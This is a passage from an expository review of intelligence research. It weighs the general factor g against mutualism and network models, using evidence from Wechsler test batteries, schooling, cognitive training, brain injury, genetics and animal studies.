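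Later studies have given mixed results. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non-verbal reasoning in children* followed children from 7 to 13, some of whom had a language disorder, and tested their reasoning with a block-design task. The effects again ran in both directions, ranging from 0.13 to 0.28. Deserno, Fuhrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal development of language and fine motor skills*, studied infants with and without developmental delays. Language and fine motor skills improved together, but the researchers described them as correlated but not coupled, so abilities can develop in step without a detectable effect of one on the other. The mutualism model allows for some missing links as long as most are positive, which makes it harder to refute by testing a single pair of abilities.

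Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that fluid reasoning and associative learning (forming connections between pieces of information) strengthen each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, could not obtain the data, so they simulated scores with the same correlations, which are enough to reproduce the results of these models. Using the original method, they found that learning had a positive effect on later reasoning, but reasoning's effect on later learning was not statistically significant. When they analyzed changes in scores, they found no effect either way. A model with no direct effects between the two abilities also fitted well. It assumes that each child has a stable level of both abilities and that temporary influences raise or lower both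 scores together.

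## Network models fitted to intelligence test batteries

According to the mutualism model, some abilities directly affect others. Researchers look for signs of these effects by fitting a psychometric network, which has no factors. Each test is a node, and a line joins two tests if they have a partial correlation, meaning that they still correlate among people with the same scores on all the other tests.

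### Drawing the lines

Suppose tests of arithmetic, vocabulary and memory all correlate with one another at 0.5. To hold memory constant, a researcher predicts each person's arithmetic and vocabulary scores from their memory score and keeps only the errors in the predictions. The best prediction of either standard score is half the memory score, which accounts for 0.25 of the variance and leaves 0.75. Memory also accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 of what arithmetic and vocabulary share, so:

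partial correlation = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3

The other two pairs give the same result, so the network is a triangle with a strength of 1/3 on each side. If the correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary had been only 0.25, memory would have accounted for all of it, and there would be no line between them.

Kan, van der Maas and Levine (2019), in *Extending psychometric network analysis*, give examples from a short battery that 1,876 Americans aged 35 to 54 took by telephone. Scores for recalling a list of words and completing number series correlated at 0.20, but their partial correlation was only 0.01. Scores for recalling the list immediately and recalling it later correlated at 0.76, and their partial correlation was still 0.73.

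A network with every possible line reproduces any table of correlations perfectly, so researchers can't test it by how well it fits. They therefore remove lines too weak to distinguish from zero and check whether the remaining lines still reproduce the correlations.

Two tests may have a direct link even if the network shows no line between them. If 15 tests all correlated at 0.5, the partial correlation between any two would be only 0.067, because the other 13 would account for most of what they share. With 1,800 people and a significance level of 1 per cent, a researcher would wrongly remove about four in ten of the lines.

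### The Wechsler comparisons

The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale has 15 subtests, so a network of them can have up to 105 lines. Kan, van der Maas and Levine used the correlations from 1,800 Americans aged 16 to 89 to compare a network with a model that has *g* at the top and four group factors below it, for verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) fitted a network and a similar model with five group factors to the scores of 1,112 Hungarians.

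| Sample | Model | Adjustable values | Chi-square | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Network | 64 | 129.94 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| United States | *g* and four group factors | 34 | 922.56 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Hungary | Network | 87 | 50.50 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Hungary | *g* and five group factors | 35 | 389.21 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

Chi-square measures the gap between the correlations a model implies and the observed ones, so lower is better. The CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the tests are unrelated, with 1 the best value. The RMSEA measures misfit while allowing for the number of adjustable values. Researchers usually call an RMSEA below 0.05 good and one below 0.08 acceptable. By these standards, the fit of the *g* models is acceptable and that of the networks is good.

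Kan and colleagues concluded that their results were evidence against *g* and in favour of mutualism, though they did not exclude common influences such as genes or education. Schmank and colleagues also saw evidence against *g*, but they connected their network with process overlap theory, which two of them had proposed. In the mutualism model, a line in the network stands for one ability influencing another, whereas in process overlap theory it stands for processes that two tests share. A network that fits well doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

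Schmank and colleagues also warned readers not to compare the fit of their two models directly. They had specified the factor model in advance but had used the Hungarian scores themselves to choose the network's lines.

### How much of the misfit comes from *g*

Kan and colleagues also fitted a model without *g*, in which the same four group factors could correlate freely. Its chi-square was 896.70, compared with 922.56 for the model with *g*, so about 97 per cent of the *g* model's misfit was present before *g* was added. That misfit came from requiring each subtest to belong to a single group and share nothing else with any other subtest. A network can add a line between any two subtests that have something extra in common.

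Adding *g* made the fit slightly worse, and with 1,800 people the difference is statistically significant. The data depart slightly from the pattern that a single factor above the four groups would produce. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling*, made the same comparison in three American age groups. The model with *g* fitted significantly worse among people aged 20 to 54 and 55 to 69, but not among those aged 16 to 19.

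The 2019 study by Kan and colleagues also analyzed a second dataset, from 301 schoolchildren who took nine tests. The factor model had only three group factors, and with three, a model that places *g* above them fits exactly as well as one that lets them correlate freely. The network fitted better than both models, but this can't count against *g*, because removing *g* would not have improved the factor model's fit.

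The network's advantage over these models is therefore real, but it mainly shows that dividing the subtests into separate groups is too simple, and it has very little bearing on the common-cause claim.

### The price of flexibility

A model with more adjustable values can fit the data more closely, including chance features of one sample. To correct for this, researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In these comparisons it amounts to chi-square plus a penalty for each adjustable value, and researchers prefer the model with the lower total. The penalty per value is the natural logarithm of the sample size, about 7.5 for the American sample and 7.0 for the Hungarian one.

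In the American sample, the network does much better than the *g* model, with a BIC of 610 against 1,177. Schmank and colleagues used a version of the BIC with a milder penalty, which gave 384 for their network and 524 for the *g* model. With the standard penalty, the *g* model does better, at 635, because the network's 87 adjustable values raise its BIC to 661.

A stricter test is to choose a network's lines in one sample and see whether they fit another. Kan, de Jonge and colleagues (2020), in *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models*, chose the lines using the American scores and then fitted that network to the Hungarian scores. The network's RMSEA was 0.037, compared with 0.056 for the *g* model. The pattern of lines therefore reflects something stable about the Wechsler subtests rather than an accident of one sample.

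They also tried a bifactor model, in which every subtest depends directly on a general factor and on one group factor. They reported that the network had a lower (better) BIC than either factor model, but the published BIC values don't match the published numbers of adjustable values. Recalculated from the chi-square results, the network's BIC is still 22 points lower than the *g* model's, but 28 points higher than the bifactor model's. By this criterion, then, the best summary of the Hungarian scores includes a general factor. This result doesn't straightforwardly support *g* theory, though, because Kan and colleagues argue that a bifactor model describes the correlations without explaining them and conflicts with the usual theory of *g*.

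The 2020 paper was a reply to Dennis McFarland, who had objected that researchers were comparing networks and factor models on different correlations. In his own analysis, factor models did better on the ordinary correlations and networks did better on the partial ones. Kan and colleagues answered that both kinds of model should be judged by how well they reproduce the ordinary correlations. McFarland's software had treated the network's partial correlations as ordinary ones, so his figures for the network were invalid. Schmank and colleagues also replied to him in 2021. They found that both kinds of model fitted adequately and argued that researchers should choose the one that matches their theory of intelligence. If researchers choose a network for that reason, their choice can't also be evidence for the theory.

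### Simulated test scores

Kan, van der Maas and Levine checked whether network models outperform the *g* model merely because they are flexible. They simulated 1,000 samples of 1,800 people from the *g* model and fitted the competing models to each. The *g* model had the best BIC in 99.8 per cent of the samples, and the network model never did. If the *g* model had been exactly right for the real Wechsler scores, the network model would almost certainly not have had the best BIC for them.

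But the simulations did not include a general cause combined with small overlaps between particular subtests. For instance, two speed tests might both depend on how quickly someone handles a pencil. The standard *g* model leaves out these overlaps, so a more flexible model could fit the data better even if the *g* model were right about the general cause.

Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, extended the simulations to bifactor models, which fitted better than *g* models with group factors in more than 90 per cent of published comparisons. They generated 1,000 datasets from each of three models: a bifactor model, a *g* model and a network. The bifactor model always fitted better than the *g* model when the scores came from a network, and also when they came from a bifactor model. Either a network or a bifactor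 model could therefore explain the published pattern.

They considered the network more plausible because a true bifactor model should fit almost perfectly, and bifactor models of real scores don't. The same argument counts against the networks, because the chi-square test rejected the American Wechsler network even in the sample used to choose its lines.

Kan and colleagues accept that statistical analysis alone can never show what produced the scores. They call for simulations in which none of the competing models is true, to measure how readily network models fit data generated by some other process. Until researchers have done this, it is hard to know how strongly a network model's better fit supports that model.

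### Two explanations for the same correlations

Even a perfect fit would not show whether the tests influence one another or share a common cause. In the example with three tests, a network with lines of 1/3 produces correlations of 0.5. A single factor with loadings of 0.71 produces the same correlations, and therefore the same partial correlations, so a researcher would draw the same triangle in either case. The lines remain under a common cause because a memory score measures that cause imperfectly, so holding memory constant does not hold the cause constant.

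This can also happen when a battery's correlations are unequal. Kan, van der Maas and Levine constructed a mutualism model for Spearman's six school measures that implies exactly the same correlations as his one-factor model. Its links range in strength from 0.28 between classics and French to 0.07 between pitch and music.

Van der Maas and colleagues describe a similar equivalence for questions scored as right or wrong. The Ising model, originally a model of magnetism, is a network of nodes that each have two possible states. Positively linked nodes tend to be in the same state. The model is statistically equivalent to a type of test model in which underlying abilities determine a person's chance of answering each question correctly.

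Some networks have no matching simple factor model, so the comparisons can rule out particular models. But a defender of *g* can add another small factor, or let two subtests share variance that the factors don't explain, and fit the scores again. Kan, van der Maas and Levine recommend following people over time as a better way to decide between *g* and mutualism.

### Networks of facts and procedures

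The lines in a Wechsler network describe differences across a sample, so they don't show how any one person's abilities are connected. In *The Wiring of Intelligence*, Savi, Marsman and colleagues (2019) proposed a model in which each person has a different network. Its nodes are facts and procedures that the person either has or hasn't mastered, such as "7 + 7 = 14" or counting on one's fingers.

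Their example is Cornelius, a six-year-old. He learned "7 + 7 = 14" by heart from his brother, so this fact is not connected to anything else. His answers to 2 + 2 and 2 + 3 are connected to counting. He has misunderstood how to add a two-digit number, and this one mistake connects a group of problems that he gets wrong.

The main rule of the model is that two nodes can be connected only if the person has mastered both or neither. Suppose there are just two nodes and every combination that the rule permits is equally likely:

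| | Connected | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Both mastered | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Neither mastered | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Only one mastered | 0 | 2/6 |

The nodes match in four of the six cases and differ in two, so their correlation across people is 4/6 − 2/6, or 1/3. In larger networks, any two nodes might be connected through others, so all the correlations are positive. To produce group factors as well, Savi and colleagues made connections more likely within a subject than between subjects. They simulated 1,000 people with 96 nodes in four subjects and found that all the correlations were positive and were highest within each subject.

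Unlike a shared factor, the model explains why one person's mistakes come in groups, how two people with the same total score can know different things, and how differences between people could arise by chance. In one simulation, everyone started with nothing mastered and no connections, and developed under the same rules. Small early differences in what they had mastered grew before levelling off.

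Savi and colleagues illustrate this with an urn that contains one black and one white marble. Someone draws a marble at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the process is carried out with many such urns, some end up mostly white and others mostly black. If white marbles stand for useful experiences and black ones for misconceptions, two children with the same start and the same teaching could end up with very different abilities.

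Reproducing the positive manifold is weaker support for the model, because the rule about connected nodes makes negative correlations impossible. Savi and colleagues also chose the connection probabilities in their simulations rather than estimating them from real test scores. When the simulated networks grew beyond about 100 nodes, the simulated people began to split into one group that had mastered nearly everything and another that had mastered very little. Intelligence tests don't normally divide people this way.

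The evidence for widening gaps is also mixed. Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, note that some studies find the gaps closing, and that measurement error makes either pattern hard to establish. They also acknowledge that the mathematics describes a settled network, not the process of learning. Adding and removing facts and connections as a child learns could break the model's rules, and the correlations would then no longer be guaranteed to stay positive. The 2019 paper suggested three ways around this problem, but Savi and colleagues concede that all have limitations and that a solution may require a different kind of model.

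## Schooling, training, brain injury and genes as tests of a single cause

A single cause, overlapping processes and mutual help among abilities can all produce the same correlations between tests, but they differ in what should happen when one part of the system changes. Suppose every pair of tests in a battery correlates at about 0.5, and practice raises people's scores on one test by 0.8 standard deviations. How much their scores on the other tests improve depends on the model and on what the practice changed.

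| Model | What the practice improves | Which other tests improve | Gain on each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cause | The cause itself | All, in proportion to their loadings | 0.8 |
| Single cause | Something specific to the practised test | None | 0 |
| Overlapping processes | Every process the test uses | Those that share the processes | About 0.4 |
| Overlapping processes | Only processes that no other test uses | None | 0 |
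| Mutualism | The resource for one ability | All, slowly | About 0.13 |

The first figure assumes equal loadings. In Thomson's bonds model, two tests of equal size that correlate at 0.5 share half their bonds, so half the gain carries over. The mutualism figure comes from the simulation with 16 abilities and links of 0.05, where raising one resource adds six times as much to its own ability as to any other. The gains in the other abilities appear only as those abilities grow.

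A gain on only one test can refute the claim that a particular activity improves *g*, but not the existence of a single cause, because the activity may have left that cause unchanged.

### Schooling

Schooling raises IQ scores. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob covered 142 estimates of the effect from 42 datasets and more than 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the results for three stages of education. Starting school a year earlier added 5.23 IQ points, about a third of a standard deviation. An extra year of basic education added 2.06 points, and an extra year of higher education added 1.20.

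The estimates for basic education are more trustworthy because they come from natural experiments. For instance, a child born just before the cut-off date for starting school gets a year more schooling than a child born just after. The estimate for higher education doesn't come from a natural experiment, and it shrinks when the analysis allows for unreliable test scores.

An IQ score combines many tests, so it can rise because *g* rises or because several particular skills improve. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tried to find out which happens with more schooling. They studied 1,091 Scots born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11 in a national survey. At about 70, the participants took ten tests, including memory for stories, block patterns, matching symbols to digits and repeating digits backwards.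 The researchers compared models that all controlled for the score at 11 but differed in how years of schooling affected the later scores.

| Schooling acts on | Chi-square | Extra adjustable values | AIC above the best model | BIC above the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* only | 237.40 | 0 | 19.1 | 0 |
| *g* and two tests | 224.22 | 2 | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| Seven tests directly | 206.32 | 6 | 0 | 10.9 |

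Ritchie and colleagues compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds 2 points to a model's misfit for each adjustable value. The model without any effect on *g* was clearly the best, and they concluded that schooling improves particular skills. That model remained the best after several changes to the analysis, although in one case it beat the model with both kinds of effect by less than 2 points.

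The result depends more on the choice of criterion than these checks suggest. The BIC, calculated here from the published chi-square values, adds 7 points for each adjustable value in a sample of this size, and it favours the model in which schooling acts only through *g*. All three models fit about equally well in absolute terms, with an RMSEA of 0.06. The study therefore provides some support for specific effects but does not establish them.

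In the model with direct effects, schooling had its largest effect on memory for stories, which improved by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of schooling (just over a year). It had no significant effect on three tests, all of which require people to hold and rearrange information in working memory. This would fit process overlap theory if schools mainly teach content and don't affect executive processes. But Ritchie and colleagues cite a study that suggests schools do affect them. People required by a British law to stay in school until 15 instead of 14 did better at around 70 on both memory and executive tasks.

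Nobody assigned the Scottish children to longer or shorter schooling, and a single score at 11 is an imperfect measure of their ability at that age. Children who were more able than their score indicated probably stayed on longer, which would look like an effect of schooling on *g*. That bias can't explain why the results favour effects on specific skills instead, but they could also be biased in that direction if children who already had good memories for stories were more likely to stay.

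*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a 2020 review, points out that the interpretation of schooling's effects on specific abilities depends on the theory of *g*. If *g* is a cause, schooling appears not to change it. If *g* emerges from narrower abilities that influence one another, schooling can act only on those abilities, so the absence of a direct effect on *g* is expected.

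This is harder for mutualism to explain, because it predicts that the narrower gains should spread to other abilities. If schooling directly improved seven of the 16 abilities in the simulation, the other nine would eventually gain 58 per cent as much. The seven Scottish tests improved by roughly 0.1 on average, which implies a gain of about 0.06 on the three working memory tests. That is about the smallest effect the study could detect, so its failure to find one is only weak evidence against mutualism. There is stronger evidence that IQ can rise without a rise in *g*, whatever *g* turns out to be.

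### Practice on memory and reasoning tasks

Training experiments give researchers more control, because they decide who practises and what. They are mostly interested in far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike those practised. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies of working memory training. People gained about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks identical or very similar to the practised ones, and about 0.3 on other working memory tasks. On tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic, the average gain was below 0.1.

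*Cognitive Training* pooled many such meta-analyses and found no far transfer from any kind of cognitive training that researchers had studied. The remaining differences between meta-analyses were no larger than chance would produce, so there was no sign that training works for any particular group of people or tasks.

Some researchers read the evidence more favourably. *Cognitive and Brain Aging*, an editorial introducing studies of older people, reports that reviews mainly show small to medium far transfer. The studies it introduces had mixed results. In one, three weeks of memory practice at home improved several language skills. In another, where the comparison group was also given an activity, puzzle games improved performance only on similar tasks. Giving the comparison group an activity matters because people who expect to improve may try harder at the final test.

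A gain below 0.1 is far smaller than the 0.8 expected if practice had improved a single cause, or the 0.4 expected if it had improved every process that a memory task uses. This result is hardest to reconcile with the view that working memory produces *g* and that these exercises enlarge it. Defenders can keep the first claim by giving up the second. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* suggests that people may learn strategies that help with only certain tasks, such as a way of grouping the items on a list. It also suggests that reasoning tests need other executive processes, which the training doesn't change.

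The gain of 0.3 on unpractised memory tasks still needs an explanation. According to *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, researchers expect transfer when two tasks share components. Training has therefore apparently improved something that memory tasks share but reasoning tests make little use of. Process overlap theory is consistent with this result if the shared component is specific to memory, but not if it is an executive process that nearly every test requires.

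Mutualism predicts a gain of only about 0.13, and only after the other abilities have had time to grow. Some of the training programmes lasted only 10 or 12 hours. An experiment that followed children for years would test mutualism much more fairly, but it would need about 900 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting so small a gain. The training results so far show that practising memory tasks does not raise *g*. They count most against theories which predict that this practice should strengthen a process that all the tests in the battery share.

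### Damage to the brain

Injury can remove part of the system. If *g* had a location in the brain, the obvious candidate would be the multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes. *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* explains that these regions become active during many kinds of difficult tasks. The neuroscientist John Duncan regards them as central to organising behaviour.

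*Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* reports that Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues found losses of fluid reasoning selectively associated with damage to these frontal and parietal regions. This is further evidence against Thomson's original idea that bonds are scattered all over the brain. But it doesn't decide between Spearman's theory and process overlap theory, because a network of several separate regions might support either one ability or a collection of executive processes.

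People with frontal lobe damage often keep a normal IQ, which for a long time seemed to be evidence against a role for the frontal lobes in intelligence. Duncan's explanation, according to *Binet's Error*, is that IQ tests also measure crystallised ability, which can survive damage that impairs fluid ability. He devised a task in which people watch pairs of letters and digits and follow a few simple rules. Patients with frontal damage often fail to act on a rule that they understand and remember, which he calls goal neglect.

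*A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence*, however, cites work by Daniel Tranel and colleagues, who found no link between frontal damage and lower scores on a matrix reasoning test meant to measure fluid intelligence. Later work by the same group and others pointed to a limited network spread across the frontal and parietal lobes. The brain areas implicated also vary with the test. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* lists studies that implicate the left frontal pole, the left temporo-parietal area and several bundles of connecting fibres, but notes that some of these studies used tests that do not measure fluid intelligence well.

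Specific losses are easier to demonstrate. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* compared 33 patients who had frontal damage with about 50 healthy people. The patients scored 0.46 standard deviations lower on fluid intelligence but 1.30 lower on verbal fluency, which tests how many words a person can produce that fit a rule. The difference in fluency remained after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. Patients with damage on the left produced fewer words than those with damage on the right, although the two groups did not differ significantly on fluid intelligence. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also concludes that fluency, with words or drawn designs, cannot be reduced to fluid intelligence.

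Fluency fell almost three times as far as fluid reasoning, even though fluid reasoning has one of the highest loadings on g of any ability. If the damage had acted only through a single cause, each loss would have been in proportion to the test's loading. The injuries must therefore have affected something more specific as well. All the theories, including Spearman's, allow for this.

Preserved vocabulary after brain injury is a problem for a single cause, because vocabulary tests load highly on *g*, and an injury that damaged the cause of *g* should lower scores on them too. A defender of a single cause can answer that people need *g* to learn words but not to retain them. The correlation between vocabulary and reasoning in adults would then originate partly in childhood, as it does in the mutualism model.

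Lesion studies therefore rule out the version of *g* in which every test draws equally on one resource at the moment of testing. A stronger test would compare people's scores on a broad battery before and after a brain injury, to see whether scores fall more on tests with higher *g* loadings.

### Shared genes

Genes have an advantage over schooling and training as a test of a single cause because a person's test scores can't change their DNA. Researchers measure how far two tests depend on the same genes with a genetic correlation, which is the correlation between the genetic effects on each test. *Intelligence indexes generalist genes for cognitive abilities* reports that in more than a dozen studies, mostly of twins, genetic correlations between abilities were consistently above 0.50. The abilities themselves correlated at only about 0.30.

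De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, looked for the same pattern directly in DNA. They used seven short tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study, each taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people. The genetic correlations between the tests were all positive and averaged 0.53, and a genetic general factor accounted for 58 per cent of the genetic variance in the tests. Its share ranged from 95 per cent for a task of alternating between numbers and letters to 9 per cent for reaction time, and was 51 per cent for verbal and numerical problems. In a separate Scottish sample of 6,950 people who took four other tests, the average genetic correlation was 0.52.

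The test scores correlated at an average of only 0.23. Part of the gap between this figure and the genetic correlations comes from measurement error, which weakens correlations between scores but not genetic correlations. The gap therefore overstates how much more closely the tests are related genetically than in their scores. The verbal and numerical test has a reliability of 0.65. If all seven tests had that reliability, correcting for error would raise 0.23 to about 0.36.

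A genetic general factor can also arise when each gene directly affects only one ability. In the mutualism example, vocabulary and reasoning each promote the other's growth with a strength of 0.2. Suppose one set of genes affects only the resource for vocabulary and another only the resource for reasoning. A gene that adds 1 to the vocabulary resource then adds 1.04 to vocabulary and 0.21 to reasoning, because a larger vocabulary helps reasoning to develop. The genetic correlation between the two abilities is 0.38, although no gene acts directly on both. With more abilities, all the genetic correlations would be positive, and a factor analysis of them would yield a genetic *g*.

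On this account, genetic correlations between abilities should start low and rise as children grow. *Generalist Genes* reports that they do strengthen across the life span, but a single cause whose influence grew with age would have the same effect.

Individual stretches of DNA, or loci, provide a finer test. De la Fuente and colleagues found 30 loci associated with genetic *g*. They also checked whether each locus affected the seven tests in the proportions that the loadings imply, and found 24 that did not. Three loci were on both lists, which leaves 27 of the 30 whose effects look general. One of the exceptions was in the gene APOE, a known risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. This locus was related to most of the tests roughly as genetic *g* would predict, but not to the verbal and numerical problems, on which scores hardly differ with age.

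The simplest version of mutualism has difficulty explaining the 27 general loci. With 16 abilities, a gene that acted on one resource would affect the corresponding ability six times as much as any other, and with enough data it would appear among the exceptions. But single loci have such small effects that the check may miss many exceptions. Some genes may also act on many resources at once. *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* identified 76 genes that seem to act across all seven tests, and linked them to processes in general nervous system development. It found another 62 that affect individual tests by other routes.

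Genes that influence the whole brain would be common causes of test scores, but there are many such genes, and each may work differently. The common-cause claim requires their effects to pass through one ability or property of the brain before reaching the tests. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Fuerst (2025), in *Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective*, tested this with four datasets, three American and one British. They summarised people's genetic differences in a single factor and compared models in which it acted through *g*, directly on the tests, or both. Earlier studies of this kind had mostly favoured the route through *g*. The combined model fitted best in all four datasets, and 31 to 81 per cent of the genetic effects passed through *g*.

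That range is very wide. The method also treats an influence as passing through *g* whenever it raises all the scores in proportion to their loadings, even if it acts on many separate processes. In a later analysis of four genetic datasets, Sarraf and colleagues found that the direct effects were stronger for tests of knowledge than for tests of fluid reasoning. They propose two general factors, one an index that arises mainly from knowledge and the other a cause connected with reasoning.

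Recent genetic research has also moved away from a single factor. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* extended the UK Biobank analysis to 12 measures, which fell into three genetic clusters. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) examined how genetic *g* relates to 20 other traits. For five of them, including educational attainment, the pattern across the tests suggested more specific genetic links as well. Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2026) separated reaction time, fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge to study how each is genetically linked with mental illness. Earlier researchers had largely studied these links as if cognition were one thing.

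DNA provides the best evidence so far that some causes of test scores are broad. This evidence strengthens the summary claim, at least for the British people of European ancestry in de la Fuente and colleagues' samples. It does not establish that these causes converge on a single ability, and the researchers say their discoveries are not enough to determine what produces the positive manifold.

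## General factors in mice, apes and comparisons between species

The evidence so far compares people with one another, but researchers have also looked for general factors in other animals. Some give several tasks to many members of one species and calculate correlations across individuals, as psychologists do with people. Others give each species one score per task and calculate correlations across species. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, use *g* for a general factor found among individuals and *G* for one found among species. A ranking of species would need something like *G*, but the human evidence concerns *g*, so it supports such a ranking only if the two are linked.

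### Individuals of one species

In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks, which included recognising a smell, avoiding a place and navigating a maze. According to *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, each task made different sensory and motor demands, and the researchers chose a genetically varied strain so that the mice would differ as much as possible. Performance on all the tasks correlated positively, and one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. If that factor is the first principal component, the average correlation between tasks was about 0.22, roughly half the average in humans.

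Mice might do well on every task because they are fitter or calmer, not because they learn better. Burkart and colleagues describe a later study that compared the general factor in 43 mice with 21 other measures. Swimming speed, balance and fear did not explain the general factor. Mice that explored more tended to have higher scores, but a drug that reduced anxiety increased exploration without improving learning. In another experiment, training the working memory of mice raised their general factor scores, mainly by improving selective attention. Similar training has not raised general factor scores in people. The experiment involved only 29 mice, but process overlap theory predicts this kind of result.

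Most animal studies are small, and in a small sample, chance correlations can produce a large first component even if the tasks are unrelated. The last column of this table gives the component's estimated average size in that case.

| Animals | Tasks | First component's share | Average share if the tasks were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 mice | 5 | 38% | about 28% |
| 21 bowerbirds | 6 | 27.5% | about 30% |
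| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | 34% | about 33% |
| 11 bowerbirds | 6 | 44% | about 36% |

The result for the mice is well above the chance level, and several other samples of mice have given similar results. The result for the birds is close to chance. Burkart and colleagues worry mainly that small samples will hide a real general factor, but small samples can also produce a false one.

Some studies have found no general factor. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports that tasks did not correlate significantly in a wild population and that the first component accounted for 20.4 per cent of the variance. The paper uses a common criterion for *g*, which requires every task to load positively on the first component and that component to account for more than 30 per cent of the variance. Three uncorrelated tasks would meet the variance requirement,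 while ten tasks would need an average correlation of about 0.22. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* notes that song sparrows' scores gave two factors rather than one, perhaps because individual birds did not perform consistently from year to year.

### Tamarins and chimpanzees

In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, on 11 tasks. The tasks covered abilities such as memory, judging quantities and suppressing a habitual response. The analysis supported a general factor but no group factors.

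The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed. Esther Herrmann and colleagues analysed 15 tasks taken by 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. They found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, but no general factor in either group. This is weak evidence against *g* in chimpanzees, because the same tasks did not reveal it in the children either.

William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 13 tasks from the same battery to 99 other chimpanzees and did find a general factor. About half of the variation in the animals' scores on this factor was heritable, and the results held up when the researchers retested 86 of the chimpanzees two years later. But the tasks' loadings on the factor varied widely, from 0.05 to 0.61 in a later analysis of the same data, so at least one task was almost unrelated to it.

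Burkart and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from the choice of analysis. Herrmann's team sorted the tasks into categories in advance, whereas Hopkins's team derived the factors from the correlations. Analysts also often rotate factors, which means redefining them so that each task loads mainly on one. In Hopkins's chimpanzee data, the general factor was visible before rotation but not after it. Burkart and colleagues recommend the unrotated version. However, any set of positive correlations yields a general factor before rotation, so a better argument for the chimpanzee factor is that it was larger than the factors that random data produce.

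### Whole species as the unit

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) combined published experiments on 24 groups of primates, mostly genera, from lemurs and their relatives to the great apes. The experiments used nine kinds of laboratory task, including reaching food by a detour and reversal learning, in which the previously correct choice becomes the wrong one. Some groups did better than others fairly consistently, and the great apes did best. Burkart and colleagues report a figure of 85 per cent for the general factor, but they describe it in one place as the proportion of species rankings the factor predicted correctly and in another as the proportion of variance it explained.

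Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) used reports of natural behaviour instead of experiments. For 62 primate species, they counted reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food. One component accounted for 65 per cent of the variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the five measures. Their general factor also correlated with the one from Deaner's laboratory tasks.

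These percentages are higher than those for mice, but this doesn't show that the *G* of primates is more real than the *g* of mice. Burkart and colleagues point out that a more varied sample gives a larger first factor, and 20 species that range from lemurs to apes will differ more than 20 species of one genus. Species averages also contain less random error than individual scores.

### Counting published observations

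Counts of published reports let researchers include species that nobody has tested in a laboratory, but the counts are very uneven. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* notes that three genera account for 96 per cent of the recorded cases of tool use in primates: chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys. These genera are still far above the average after researchers correct the counts for how much each species has been studied.

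A few extreme cases can create a strong correlation. Suppose 59 species have unrelated scores on two measures, and another three score 4 standard deviations above the average of those 59 on both. The correlation across all 62 is then 0.44. Three species would stand out, but a single scale would describe the other 59 poorly.

In a commentary published with the article by Burkart and colleagues, David Shuker and colleagues argue that correcting for research effort leaves another bias. An hour watching a group of 40 monkeys provides four times as many chances to see something unusual as an hour watching a group of 10. Species that live in large groups will therefore have more recorded cases of innovation, deception and tool use, even if their members are no more inventive. Diet also links the measures. Leaf-eating primates tend to live in smaller groups and have less need to use tools or dig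 out hidden food, so these behaviours can vary together without depending on the same mental ability.

Burkart and colleagues reply that counts containing only noise would not correlate strongly with brain size. That is true of random noise, but a bias towards large groups would also correlate with brain size if large-brained species tend to live in larger groups. The agreement with Deaner's experiments is better evidence, because the number of animals in a wild group does not affect how many trials a captive monkey needs to learn a task.

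### Tasks that suit one species

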